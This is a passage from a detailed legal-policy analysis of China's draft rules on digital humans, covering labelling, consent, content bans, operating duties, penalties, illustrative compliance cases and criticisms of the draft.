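Du Cuilan, of the national computer emergency response centre, told Wang that service users must take the same responsibility as providers for disclosure, content review and emergency response. A brand therefore couldn't assume that its supplier's price included compliance.

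Chen sums up how responsibility is divided between providers and users as "whoever actually controls it is finally responsible". This is easy to apply to a scripted host, since the seller approved the script. It's harder when a language model makes up a claim during a conversation. The seller put the host on air, but the supplier may have trained the model and written its instructions. The livestream measures already hold the operator responsible in a shopping broadcast, but under Chen's principle either company could be responsible for a virtual persona that chats with followers and sells nothing live.

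The rules would apply to individuals as well as organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. They could therefore cover Jin Yu, the comedian who performs through an avatar, even without a company. They probably wouldn't cover a digital human that only trains new staff on the rice cooker company's internal network, because it doesn't serve the public.

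### The label

Article 13 requires a prominent notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) from the moment the service starts. The notice must stay in the area where the digital human appears for as long as the figure is on display.

Accounts of the article differ on who must show the notice. Tang says the duty falls on companies that provide interactive services, which would leave out many brands and most recorded advertisements. Huang lists service providers, service users and distribution platforms. Huang's version is more likely to be right because it follows the article in much more detail and agrees with Du's statement that users share the duty to disclose.

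One notice could presumably satisfy all three parties. The supplier's software would add it, the seller would leave it on, and the platform would check that it was there. Wondershare's software lets the seller turn the AI label on or off with a tick box. Software like this would need to change, or at least make the seller's duty very clear. Huang recommends that the supplier and the brand specify in their contract who adds the notice.

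Article 13 also requires compliance with the national rules on labelling AI-generated content, so a virtual host made with AI would need both the notice and the existing AI label. A caption such as "AI-generated digital human" might satisfy both requirements if regulators accept a combined label.

The biggest change would be for figures made without AI, such as a hand-drawn character moved by a performer, because Article 13 would cover them too. The required notice would have the same wording whether a performer or a language model was talking, so viewers would learn from it that the face is artificial but not whether they are talking to a person.

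In GALA's commentary *New draft rules for digital avatars and virtual humans in China*, advertising lawyers expect that neither fine print nor a notice at the start of a video would be enough. That seems right for a host who is always on screen. It is less clear what should happen when a product clip covers the host for 20 seconds while the voice continues, because the digital human then has no display area for the notice.

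Article 13 specifies the words and roughly where they go, but apparently not how big they must be. The same gap has caused problems with the AI label. In Legal Daily's *细化“显著标识”标准 完善全链条前端防护* (2026), the lawyer Wang Jun complains that sellers often meet the requirement with small print in a corner. Another lawyer quoted in the article, Li Dawei, considers a tiny corner label a typical violation. A minimum size, perhaps set as a share of screen height, would settle most of these arguments, and the CAC could still add one to the final text or a technical standard.

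### Permission to copy someone

Article 7 requires separate consent before anyone uses a person's sensitive personal information to build a model, generate an image or construct a scene. The company must also fully explain what it intends to do. The rice cooker company should therefore have to tell its employee what it will record and how it will use the recordings.

China's personal information law already includes a separate consent requirement. The draft would expressly apply it to digital humans. Because Article 7 covers "any organisation or individual", the requirement would apply to everyone in the supply chain who uses the data. If a brand sends a supplier an employee's video, each would be taking a risk by relying on the other to ask the employee for permission.

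It is unclear which aspects of a person the article protects. Faces and voices are fairly easy to recognise as sensitive information. But Silicon Intelligence cloned an agricultural expert partly from a large body of writing, and published writing may not count as sensitive, even if a model trained on it sounds very much like the author.

According to the Huanqiu report, Article 7 of the draft covers what must happen after someone withdraws consent. Huang sees withdrawal as one of the hardest problems in practice, because brands want a figure they can rely on. A contract can set out how withdrawal will work, such as how the company will take the figure off air, but it probably can't take away the right to withdraw.

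Sun Mingxi, vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, told Wang that under a second rule, nobody may offer a digital human service that is sufficient to identify a person unless that person has given separate consent. This would help with fakes that don't copy a single recording. If a supplier blends several faces into one that viewers recognise as a famous actor, the actor may never be able to prove which pictures went into the model, but would only need to show that people recognise the result.

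GALA expects the consent rules to matter particularly for "lookalike" spokespeople and for training material scraped from the internet. An advertiser that asks for "someone like" a certain actress, without using her pictures, would be taking an obvious risk. Accidental resemblance is harder to judge, because any realistic face looks like somebody, and an ordinary person's friends might recognise a figure that its maker believed was invented. Regulators would have to decide how many people must recognise the person, and whether the maker's intent matters.

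The second chapter also protects the rights to one's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information, according to Huanqiu, and CTILS adds names and intellectual property. A company with permission to copy an actor's face could still break the rules by making the digital double insult a rival or wear a costume whose design belongs to a film studio.

### The dead, national heroes and hidden performers

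A company that digitally revives a dead person would have to respect any wishes the person expressed while alive, and could not harm the lawful rights of close relatives. For example, if a late singer had refused to be recreated, a drinks brand probably couldn't recreate the singer for an advertisement, even with the family's agreement.

The rule is less helpful if the singer left no instructions, and presumably most people leave none. Respecting relatives' rights isn't quite the same as asking each of them first, and relatives may disagree. A cautious brand would get written permission from all the close relatives it could find.

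The draft would ban all commercial use of the images of heroes and martyrs, people whom the state honours for their service or sacrifice. Sun describes the ban as protecting the public interest, so a family's permission presumably wouldn't allow a liquor company to use a martyr as a virtual host. A museum guide or history lesson could still use these images, as long as it sold nothing.

Sun also mentions protection for the workers who drive digital humans, but doesn't specify which rights the draft protects. Such protection could matter to performers like the woman who played Carol in the virtual girl group A-SOUL. A rule on credit, rest breaks or reuse of recorded movements would add more than a general duty to respect workers' rights, which would mostly repeat labour law. Reuse matters because a company can keep using a performer's motion-capture data after the performer leaves.

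### False promotion and pressure to buy

Articles 11, 12 and 18 cover what digital humans may say and do. According to Huang, they ban illegal content, false promotion, telecom fraud and "maliciously inducing consumption" (恶意诱导消费).

False promotion is already illegal. GALA reads its inclusion in the draft as a sign that regulators will treat false advertising by a digital human like any other false advertising. They have already begun to do so. Legal Daily reports that in September 2026 SAMR publicised the case of a Beijing shop that paid a 5,000 yuan fine after using an AI host to claim that ordinary food could improve immunity.

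The draft would have more effect on who has to prevent false claims. Today the seller or advertiser is the obvious target for enforcement. Under the draft, suppliers would also have to monitor how customers use their digital humans. This could matter a good deal for the invented doctors used to sell supplements, since one supplier may serve hundreds of anonymous accounts.

"Maliciously inducing consumption" is the vaguest of these bans for sellers. GALA translates it as "improper inducement", which sounds broader, because a seller could act improperly without meaning any harm. Every shopping host tries to get people to buy, so the ban depends on the word "maliciously". A countdown that restarts whenever it reaches zero seems likely to count as malicious, since the seller knows the deadline is false. A real one-hour discount probably isn't malicious, even if it makes people hurry.

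Emotional appeals are harder to judge. When Xiaohai, the AI-made boy, begged viewers for one last order, the appeal to pity relied on an invented story, so regulators could treat it as false promotion without asking whether it was malicious. But a virtual host could detect that a viewer sounds lonely and become warmer just before offering a subscription, without saying anything false. Huang sensibly advises companies not to use excessive emotional design to keep people watching or buying, and not to pester those who try to leave or cancel. This advice doesn't settle how much emotion is excessive.

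Some of the content rules have little to do with shopping. Biometric Update lists bans on content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or gambling, or spreads "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for views that contradict its account of history. A digital host reading a product script is unlikely to break these rules, but viewers could lead one that chats freely into a banned subject, so sellers have another reason to limit what the language model may discuss.

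A milder rule would require companies to take steps to prevent and resist sexual innuendo, gore, horror and discriminatory material. This could affect advertisements in which a digital human promotes lingerie or horror games.

The draft would also ban using digital humans to get past face recognition, voice recognition or other identity checks. Shopping platforms verify the people behind livestream accounts, so a banned seller who used an animated face to open a new account would presumably break this rule too.

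### Children and teenagers

The draft would prohibit companies from encouraging minors to become addicted to digital human services. Companies also couldn't offer anyone under 18 a virtual romantic partner or family member, or a service that might harm their physical or mental health.

The rule with the most direct effect on commerce bars services to minors that may trigger excessive spending. Biometric Update lists it alongside the ban on virtual relationships. The obvious case is a virtual idol that gives a teenager more attention for every paid gift. A virtual host that sells collectable toys in mystery boxes might also break the rule if many of its viewers were schoolchildren.

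A seller can't easily tell whether the person typing a question is 15 or 35. A platform usually knows more, especially if the viewer has a verified account or uses a youth mode. The spending rule would therefore work better if platforms rather than sellers enforced it, for example by limiting gifts and purchases from minors' accounts. It also isn't clear what counts as excessive, since 200 yuan could be a week's food money for one teenager and a trivial sum for another.

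China's rules on AI companions already ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. The draft's protections for minors would also cover digital humans that aren't companions.

### Medical and financial uses

The draft doesn't appear to create a separate licence for digital humans that see patients or recommend shares, although Du warns about both uses. Article 3 instead requires digital human services to follow the rules of the industry they work in. Huang gives medicine, tourism, education, broadcasting and games as examples, and explains that using a digital human doesn't in itself change what an industry's rules cover.

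A hospital would be safer using a digital human to direct patients to the right department than to diagnose them. A bank's avatar might explain how to open an account, but recommending a particular share would fall under the rules on investment advice. Using an avatar wouldn't give a company permission to offer such advice if it didn't already have it.

Chen would go further and introduce licensing and full audits for medical diagnosis and financial transactions, with lighter supervision for entertainment and basic customer service. Chen proposed this in August 2026, four months after the draft came out, which also suggests that the CAC's text has no such system. For sellers, the most likely problem is a virtual host that drifts from describing a product into giving medical advice, such as from "This monitor measures blood pressure" to "your reading is nothing to worry about."

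### Running a digital human from day to day

The third chapter contains most of the operating duties. Article 15 would require service providers and users to watch for risks, prepare for emergencies and have a system for managing content. They would also need technology and staff in proportion to the size of their business, and would have to combine automatic checks with human review.

For the rice cooker company, a filter might hold back any answer that mentions health or a competitor, and an employee could check those answers and a sample of the rest. The draft apparently doesn't specify whether someone must watch while the host is on air. The phrase "in proportion" gives a small shop some room to argue that it can't employ a night-time moderator. But a shop that uses a virtual host because it has no staff awake overnight would still have to explain who does the human review, and when.

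Article 15 also requires reminders that discourage addiction. These make sense for a persona that people talk to for hours, but they fit a broadcast selling kettles badly, since most shoppers leave within minutes. Huang doesn't mention an exception for shopping.

Companies would have to keep logs and help regulators during inspections. For a host that generates its own answers, useful logs would include the viewer's question, the product information the software retrieved and the reply that aired. With all three, an investigator could tell whether the seller had entered a false warranty or the model had generated one, which the video alone would not show.

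Article 14 would require companies to use data from lawful sources, for specific purposes, and to protect it in storage and transmission. Huang points out that a retailer's digital human can draw on viewers' comments, customer service records and membership profiles as well as the source person's face. A shop may need a viewer's question about diabetes to recommend a rice cooker with a low-sugar setting, but keeping that question to advertise supplements to the same person later would be much harder to justify.

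According to CTILS, a provider that found illegal activity would have to respond in steps. It could recheck the customer's identity, issue a warning, restrict some functions or end the service. If the risk was significant, the provider would have to suspend or end the service immediately, deregister the digital human and deal with the effects.

Deregistering a figure could harm innocent customers, because many small shops rent shared standard hosts instead of making their own. If one shop used a standard host to sell fake medicine, removing the figure would also take it away from a tea grower who rents it. Closing only the offending shop's access would be fairer, though the honest shops might want a new face anyway once the old one had appeared in the news.

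Providers would also have to give people a convenient way to complain, deal with complaints promptly and report back. An actor who found a fake double could then complain to the company whose software made it, as well as to the seller and the platform, but would first have to identify that company. The hidden label that China already requires in AI-generated files should help, unless someone has removed it.

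According to Chen, the draft would make distribution platforms "gatekeepers" that must keep checking what they carry and stop illegal content from spreading. They already have similar duties for shopping livestreams, but the draft would also apply to recorded advertisements and persona accounts.

### Contracts between the parties

A provider would have to sign agreements with its technical supporters and service users. According to CTILS, these would have to cover content security and the standards for collecting, using and storing data. For a shop that rents a digital host online, this might only mean accepting longer terms before the first broadcast.

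Larger brands would probably want to negotiate. Huang suggests the supplier guarantee the source person's permission and keep its official registrations valid. The contract should also specify who owns the figure, who handles complaints, who can take the host off air in an emergency and who pays if something goes wrong. Huang would attach the source person's signed authorisation to the main contract so the brand has its own copy.

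These clauses determine who pays whom after a problem, but they wouldn't necessarily change who is responsible to the regulator. If the supplier promises to add the "digital human" notice and forgets, the rice cooker company may be able to recover its losses from the supplier, but it would still have broadcast without a notice that Article 13 requires both of them to show.

### Algorithm filing and security assessment

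Article 21 would require providers and technical supporters whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms with the CAC, a process called algorithm filing. They would follow the procedure in China's existing rules on recommendation algorithms, updating the filing when the service changed and cancelling it when the service ended.

The article would probably apply to a supplier that offers digital humans to thousands of accounts and to the developer of the language model behind them. It probably wouldn't apply to a shop that only rents a host and broadcasts on Douyin, since Huang and CTILS both describe it as covering providers and technical supporters.

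But a retailer that lets members create and publish their own digital humans becomes a provider. It would have good reason to expect to have to file, because it would no longer control what the digital humans said.

The draft would also require security assessments, according to Digital Watch. Wang describes both the assessment and the filing as links to existing systems, so companies that already comply with the deep synthesis rules should know the procedure. The companies most likely to need an assessment are again those whose services could influence large numbers of people, such as the owner of a persona that comments on the news to 10 million followers. That owner would first have to work out whether it was a provider or only a user.

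### Penalties

Article 24 has three levels, which CTILS sets out:

| Situation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | A warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline |
| Refusal to correct it, or a serious case | Suspension of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Danger to people's life or health, with harmful consequences | A fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

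The highest level of fine would apply only if a violation had harmful consequences. A virtual doctor who tells viewers to stop taking their medicine creates an immediate danger, but until the advice causes harm, regulators could treat it as a serious case and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

The fines would burden small companies much more than large ones. A fine of 100,000 yuan would cost a small shop almost as much as renting Silicon Intelligence's cheapest livestream product for two years. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan is about 0.025% of Silicon Intelligence's 2025 revenue. Suspension would hurt a large supplier far more than a fine, because all its customers' hosts could go off air at once.

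One advantage of Article 24's fixed amounts over advertising law is that regulators wouldn't need to know what anyone had paid. Wang Jun told Legal Daily that regulators calculate many advertising fines from the advertising fee, which they often can't establish, so the fines end up low. AI-made advertisements make this problem worse because they may cost almost nothing to produce.

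## What would change for sellers, advertisers and persona accounts?

A shop that already labels its virtual host and has the employee's consent would need a new caption, better records and a plan for what to do if the employee withdraws consent and the shop loses the host. The draft would change more for advertisers, who would have to keep a caption on screen for as long as a digital human appears in a recorded advertisement. Agencies that run virtual personas would have to check what they publish and keep logs. The fines are too small to worry a large seller, but a suspension could be expensive.

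The three cases below are invented illustrations. The roles would probably look like this:

| Role | Snack brand's host | Film star's double | Fifty personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source person | The employee | The star | Nobody, in principle |
| Service user | The snack brand | The advertiser and its agency | The agency |
| Service provider | The supplier of the online tool | Possibly the studio | The supplier of the online tool |
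| Distribution platform | Douyin | The apps that show the advertisement | Xiaohongshu and Douyin |

### Illustration 1: an employee withdraws consent

A snack brand sells on Douyin for eight hours a night and takes in about 4,000 yuan. Its virtual host is a clone of an employee who signed a three-year agreement. After one year she resigns and withdraws her consent.

The law already requires the brand to delete her biometric data, or at least stop using it. The first year's broadcasts remain lawful because, under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent doesn't affect what a company did while it had that consent.

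According to Duan and colleagues, the draft would also require the digital human itself to be deregistered after a withdrawal. At present, the brand might argue that it has deleted the footage and voice recordings, and that the finished host is a separate product it has paid for. The draft would make that argument much harder.

It's less clear whether deregistering means closing the host's entry in the supplier's system, erasing the trained model, or both. The brand has the consent form and the supplier has the model, so the contract should say how quickly the supplier must act once the brand tells it that the host has withdrawn consent.

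Under the Civil Code, the employee can end the three-year likeness licence early only for a good reason, and may have to pay compensation. But she can withdraw consent for the use of her biometric data at any time, without giving a reason. The digital host needs both permissions, so she can take it off air by withdrawing that consent, even while the licence is still valid. A court might then have to decide whether the brand can recover its losses from her, or whether that would punish her for using a legal right.

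Old recordings are easier to deal with. Douyin has to keep the broadcasts for at least three years, and the privacy law makes an exception for data that a company is legally required to retain. That exception doesn't cover the highlights the brand reposted as advertisements, so the brand should take those down.

The brand would then need a new host. At the speeds Huawei quotes, cloning another employee takes roughly one to two weeks. If the brand stayed off air for a week, it would lose up to 28,000 yuan in sales. In the meantime, it could rent a standard host or use a cartoon cashew, which isn't based on a real person who could leave. It couldn't safely keep the old voice and change only the face, because people might still recognise the former employee.

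Little would change for viewers. The brand already has to show an AI notice throughout the broadcast, and the draft rules would require that notice to include the words "digital human".

### Illustration 2: a film star's licensed double

A sportswear company licenses a film star's digital double for a 15-second video advertisement for its shoes. An advertising agency writes the script and a studio produces the double. The star approves the result but never goes to the studio or tries on the shoes.

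The company already needs the star's written consent for the advertisement and separate consent for the biometric data. In a 2022 article on endorsements and livestreaming, He and colleagues concluded that the real person behind a double may be liable for what it recommends. An endorser who hasn't used the product can lose the fee and be fined one to two times that amount.

The main change would be a caption with the words "digital human" for as long as the double is on screen, which could be all 15 seconds. The existing labelling measures require a visible label on an AI-generated video's opening picture and near the video player, but labels later in the video are optional. Advertisers have some reason to dislike the longer-lasting caption, since disclosure reduced clicks and short views in the large experiment with virtual influencers.

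The caption would also apply to a double made without AI, which the existing AI label probably doesn't cover. For example, artists might model the double by hand and the star might perform it in a motion-capture suit.

It isn't clear when edited footage of a real person counts as a digital human. Removing a few wrinkles surely shouldn't turn a star into a "virtual digital image", while replacing the whole face probably should. Between these, an advertiser might film the star and then use software to change only the lip movements for a version in another language. Advertisers would need examples of such cases.

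The studio's role is also uncertain. Huang describes service providers as organisations that offer digital human services directly to the public. A studio that makes one double for one client may not fit that description and could instead count as a technical supporter, which has fewer duties. The advertiser and its agency would then have to do most of the monitoring and record-keeping.

Digital Watch describes the draft as covering internet services delivered to the public, so an advertisement shown only on cinema screens would probably fall outside it. The same advertisement would need the caption if it ran on Douyin.

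Viewers also couldn't tell from the caption whether the star had given permission, so a labelled fake would look as official as a licensed double.

### Illustration 3: fifty people who don't exist

An agency runs accounts for fifty fictional women on Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Each woman has a name, a skin type and a backstory that includes problems with her landlord. Together the accounts publish 100 short videos a day, and cosmetics brands pay for recommendations.

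Jiang Debin (江德斌) wrote in a Securities Times commentary in October 2026 that virtual endorsers save sellers the fee for a real person and let them produce recommendations and reviews quickly and in large numbers. But the reviews are a problem. 三湘都市报, a newspaper in Hunan province, reported in September that many figures in online advertisements who claimed to have "personally tested" a product were AI-generated.

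An agency that runs a persona account already has to label its AI-generated videos. If the persona claims a cream cured her acne, the agency and the brand risk penalties for false advertising. Since May 2023, China's internet advertising rules have also required the word "advertisement" on posts that sell through reviews or personal experience and include a shopping link. Many of these videos therefore need two labels under existing rules.

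The draft would require a "digital human" caption whenever a persona appears. It would also require the agency to monitor risks, combine automatic checks with human review and keep logs. Agencies already have comparable duties when they run shopping livestreams, but the livestream measures often don't cover recorded videos.

The caption goes in the area where the digital human appears, which leaves a gap for text posts. A persona could publish a written review of a lipstick with a photograph of the product as the only image. There may then be no figure to label, even though readers believe that a woman called Xiaomei bought the lipstick with her own money. Her profile picture might count as a display area, but it isn't clear that a still picture is a digital human.

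The caption also would not reveal that one agency runs all fifty accounts. A shopper who sees six personas recommend the same sunscreen might take that as six separate opinions. Knowing that all six are digital humans would help, but the shopper might still assume that they belong to different people.

A separate draft, which revises the general internet rules, would ban using multiple accounts to publish illegal or harmful information in bulk or to create false trends, according to a July 2026 report by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service. An agency could presumably still run fifty honest accounts legally, but having them all praise a sunscreen on the same morning to make it look popular would be much riskier. The revision would also create a blacklist that could keep serious offenders out of the business, which might deter agencies that treat accounts as disposable.

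The cosmetics brands' position is less clear. Huang says brands will usually be service users, because they use digital humans to make or publish content. But here a brand might only send a product description and pay an invoice. As the advertiser, it would still be responsible for false claims, but it could argue that only the agency had used a digital human.

The company that builds the personas' software may already need an expert review. AI ethics rules that took effect on 2 April 2026, the day before the CAC published its draft, require one for developing systems that can mobilise the public or steer opinion. Duan and colleagues think large-scale virtual hosts and AI opinion leaders might qualify. An agency that only rents the software probably wouldn't count as a developer.

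### Which duties are new?

Compared with the existing rules, the main changes would be these:

| Subject | What applies now | What the draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual hosts in shopping livestreams | A continuous notice that the host is AI-generated | The words "digital human" |
| AI-made figures in recorded videos | A visible label at the start and near the player | A caption for as long as the figure is on screen |
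| Figures made without AI | Probably no label, except perhaps in shopping livestreams | The same caption |
| Brands and agencies outside livestreaming | Responsibility for truthful advertising and for labelling AI content | Risk monitoring, human review and logs |
| Withdrawal of consent | Stop using the data and delete it | Deregister the digital human |

The last two would take the most work. In state radio's report on Huanqiu, the law professor Yu Xun says users would go from being "technology consumers" to sharing responsibility. A brand that now rents an avatar the way it rents office software would have to show how it supervises what the avatar says.

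Most of the draft's other provisions restate existing law. Chinese law already requires separate consent for biometric data, protects a person's likeness and bans false promotion. It also requires algorithm filing and security assessments for influential services. The draft would protect well-known stage names and online nicknames, which the Civil Code already protects when their use could confuse the public.

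Even where the draft repeats existing law, a small shop that has never read the privacy law might notice a rule with "digital human" in its title. The CAC could also act against a misleading avatar under its own measures instead of leaving the case to the advertising regulator. According to Mondaq, penalties under other laws could apply as well, so a company could pay more than the draft's maximum fines.

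### Would the fines deter anyone?

The 200,000 yuan maximum is low compared with what other Chinese laws allow:

| Law | Ordinary fine | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm |
| Advertising Law, false advertising | Three to five times the advertising fee, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the fee is unknown or clearly too low | Five to ten times the fee, or 1 million to 2 million yuan |
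| Personal Information Protection Law | Up to 1 million yuan, if the company refuses to correct the problem | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

The draft's maximum fine equals the Advertising Law's minimum fine for a false advertisement whose fee is unknown. Actual advertising fines can be lower than the table suggests. The company behind Fang Taozi, the invented drama heroine, paid 68,288 yuan, and the Beijing shop whose AI host made health claims paid 5,000. Still, a seller who lies about a product generally risks heavier penalties under the Advertising Law than under the draft.

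The CAC had little freedom to set a higher maximum fine. A 2021 State Council notice limits new fines in departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if a violation endangers life, health or financial security and causes harm. This explains why the AI companion rules have the same maximum. Larger fines would need a law or a State Council regulation.

For a very large broadcast, even the maximum of 200,000 yuan is a minor expense. The doubles of Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold over 55 million yuan of goods in a little more than six hours, so the maximum was less than 0.4% of sales. Even if Luo's side had kept only 20% of sales, it would have earned that amount in about seven minutes.

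The snack brand has much more to lose. If it also keeps 20 yuan of every 100 in sales, it makes 800 yuan a night before paying for the host. The lowest fine, 10,000 yuan, would take more than 12 nights to earn back, and 100,000 yuan would take 125.

Suppose hiding the caption raises sales by 5% (an invented figure, since nobody has published a suitable test). The snack brand would gain 40 yuan of profit a night and need 250 nights to cover the lowest fine, so it would have little reason to hide the caption. A broadcast as large as Luo's would gain about 550,000 yuan in one evening, more than five times the highest fine it would normally face for a missing caption. Luo's doubles were openly advertised as AI, but another large seller might be tempted to hide the caption.

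A suspension is a better deterrent for large companies because the cost grows with their sales. If regulators stopped a broadcast like Luo's for one hour, it would lose about 9 million yuan in sales. The CAC could make the penalties more effective by explaining when it would use this power, since companies may ignore a threat they don't expect it to carry out.

The persona agency also raises the question of how regulators would count violations. If they treated fifty unlabelled accounts as one case, a fine of 100,000 yuan would come to 2,000 yuan per persona, but the total could reach 5 million yuan if they fined each account separately. Separate fines would be a much stronger deterrent, but they would be harder to justify if all fifty accounts had the same faulty caption setting.

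### What would compliance cost?

Mondaq expects the consent, labelling, filing and review requirements to raise costs but gives no figure, and nobody else seems to have published an estimate. The caption should cost almost nothing once suppliers have changed their software. Human review will probably be the largest continuing expense for most sellers.

In the earlier rice cooker example, a human host cost 60 yuan an hour and a virtual one about 17. If an employee on the same wage spent one hour checking each eight-hour broadcast, that would add 7.50 yuan per hour on air, and the virtual host would still be much cheaper. If the employee had to watch the whole broadcast, the virtual host would cost about 77 yuan an hour, more than the human host. The final rules should therefore say whether a seller can check a sample afterwards instead of watching live.

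For the persona agency, checking 100 videos a day at three minutes each would take five hours. At 60 yuan an hour, that is 3 yuan per video, which is small compared with a typical sponsorship fee. Over a year, though, the checks would cost about 110,000 yuan, slightly more than the highest ordinary fine. An agency that cared only about money might skip them and risk the fine, particularly if it expected a warning first.

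Suppliers would also have costs such as handling complaints, negotiating new contracts and removing faces from trained models. Removal could be expensive if the supplier trained one model on many people, because it might have to retrain the model to remove one of them. A clone built from a single employee's video would be much easier to delete.

### How has the industry reacted?

Digital human suppliers, platforms, brands and investors don't seem to have published detailed responses to the draft. The comments the CAC received don't appear to be public either. Large companies may have sent theirs privately, so their public silence doesn't show they are happy with the text.

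ByteDance has at least taken part in the wider discussion. The blue book its advertising business helped compile is about governing internet advertising in the age of AI, according to the financial news site 格隆汇. ByteDance sells advertising and owns Douyin, so it would benefit from rules that remove fraudulent sellers without slowing honest ones.

The AI companion rules are a better guide to how companies might behave. On 15 July 2026, the day those rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba ended a feature in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that let users build their own AI characters, according to the business news site 每经网. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature from its chatbot, Yuanbao, two weeks earlier.

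Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the site that the main reasons were high compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks. Companies couldn't be sure what counted as continuing emotional interaction, so some preferred to stop the service. Xue expected the effect on AI agents in general to be limited, because they have many other uses.

Suppliers might react to the digital human rules in a similar way, by closing tools that let anyone upload a face. They would have less reason to drop business customers, who pay more and can provide signed consent forms. A tea grower could then still rent a standard host, but might find it harder to make a cheap digital clone of a cousin.

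The comparison is limited because it is usually much easier to tell whether a video contains a digital human than whether a conversation is emotional, and the caption's wording leaves little room for doubt. The draft is vaguer about malicious inducement and deregistration, and companies may be most cautious about those provisions.

### Objections and replies

Xiangxiang Ma, a partner at the law firm Anjie Broad, wrote CTILS' analysis of the draft and makes the most detailed criticisms. One criticism is that the duties are too uniform. Large platforms already have review teams and monitoring software, while smaller ones might have to build both. Ma points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places heavier duties on platforms with more users and influence.

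The draft makes some allowance for size by asking for staff and technology in proportion to a company's operations. This answers part of the objection, but a small company can't tell from "in proportion" whether one part-time reviewer is enough. A simple threshold would help more. For example, the CAC could let sellers below a certain turnover check a sample of recordings the next morning.

Ma also objects that the draft names several roles but gives them broadly similar duties. A company that only supplies computing power has little control over what a virtual host says, and someone using an avatar for a personal creative project isn't running a business. Ma would match each duty more closely to what the company or person can control.

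Chen, the Nankai University law professor, sees the same part of the draft as its greatest strength, because dividing the industry into four groups stops companies from passing responsibility to one another. This argument works well for fake celebrities, where a victim may be able to find the toolmaker but not the seller.

Ma has the stronger argument on content review. If the snack brand and its supplier must both check the same broadcast, they may pay for the work twice, or each may assume the other has done it. Shared responsibility makes more sense for the caption, because a second check takes a few seconds. For content review, the CAC could make one company responsible for the script and another for the model's unscripted answers.

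A third criticism comes from Ma, who finds it unclear how the draft fits with the Civil Code's procedure for complaints. Under the Code, a platform that receives a proper notice from a rights holder must forward it to the accused user and take necessary measures, such as removing the content. The user can reply with evidence. Under the draft, providers that found a significant risk would have to suspend or end the service immediately and deregister the digital human. Ma worries that platforms' liability could grow by accident.

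Suppose a rival of the sportswear company complains, the day before a big sales festival, that the film star's double is a fake. Under the Civil Code, the company could answer with its licence and ask for the advertisement to be restored. But if the supplier treated the complaint as a significant risk and deregistered the double, the company might win the dispute only after the festival had ended. The CAC could avoid this by requiring suppliers to suspend a double quickly at first and deregister it only after the accused company has had a chance to reply.

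Officials say the draft is good for both business and the public. According to Li, Du Cuilan of the national computer emergency response centre argues that the draft sets clear safety boundaries while leaving room for the industry to grow. Clear duties should make contracts easier to write and give honest suppliers an advantage over those that ignore consent. But the closures under the AI companion rules show that new duties can also leave companies unsure where the boundaries lie.

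Chen supports the draft but wants supervision to depend on how a digital human is used, how deeply it interacts and how many people it reaches. Medicine and finance would get the strictest supervision, but Chen doesn't say where shopping belongs. The three cases suggest that shopping shouldn't all go in one category. The snack brand's host reads a script about nuts to a small audience, so occasional checks may be enough. Fifty personas that invent skin problems to sell creams could do more harm, even though each account has a modest following and none can hold a conversation.
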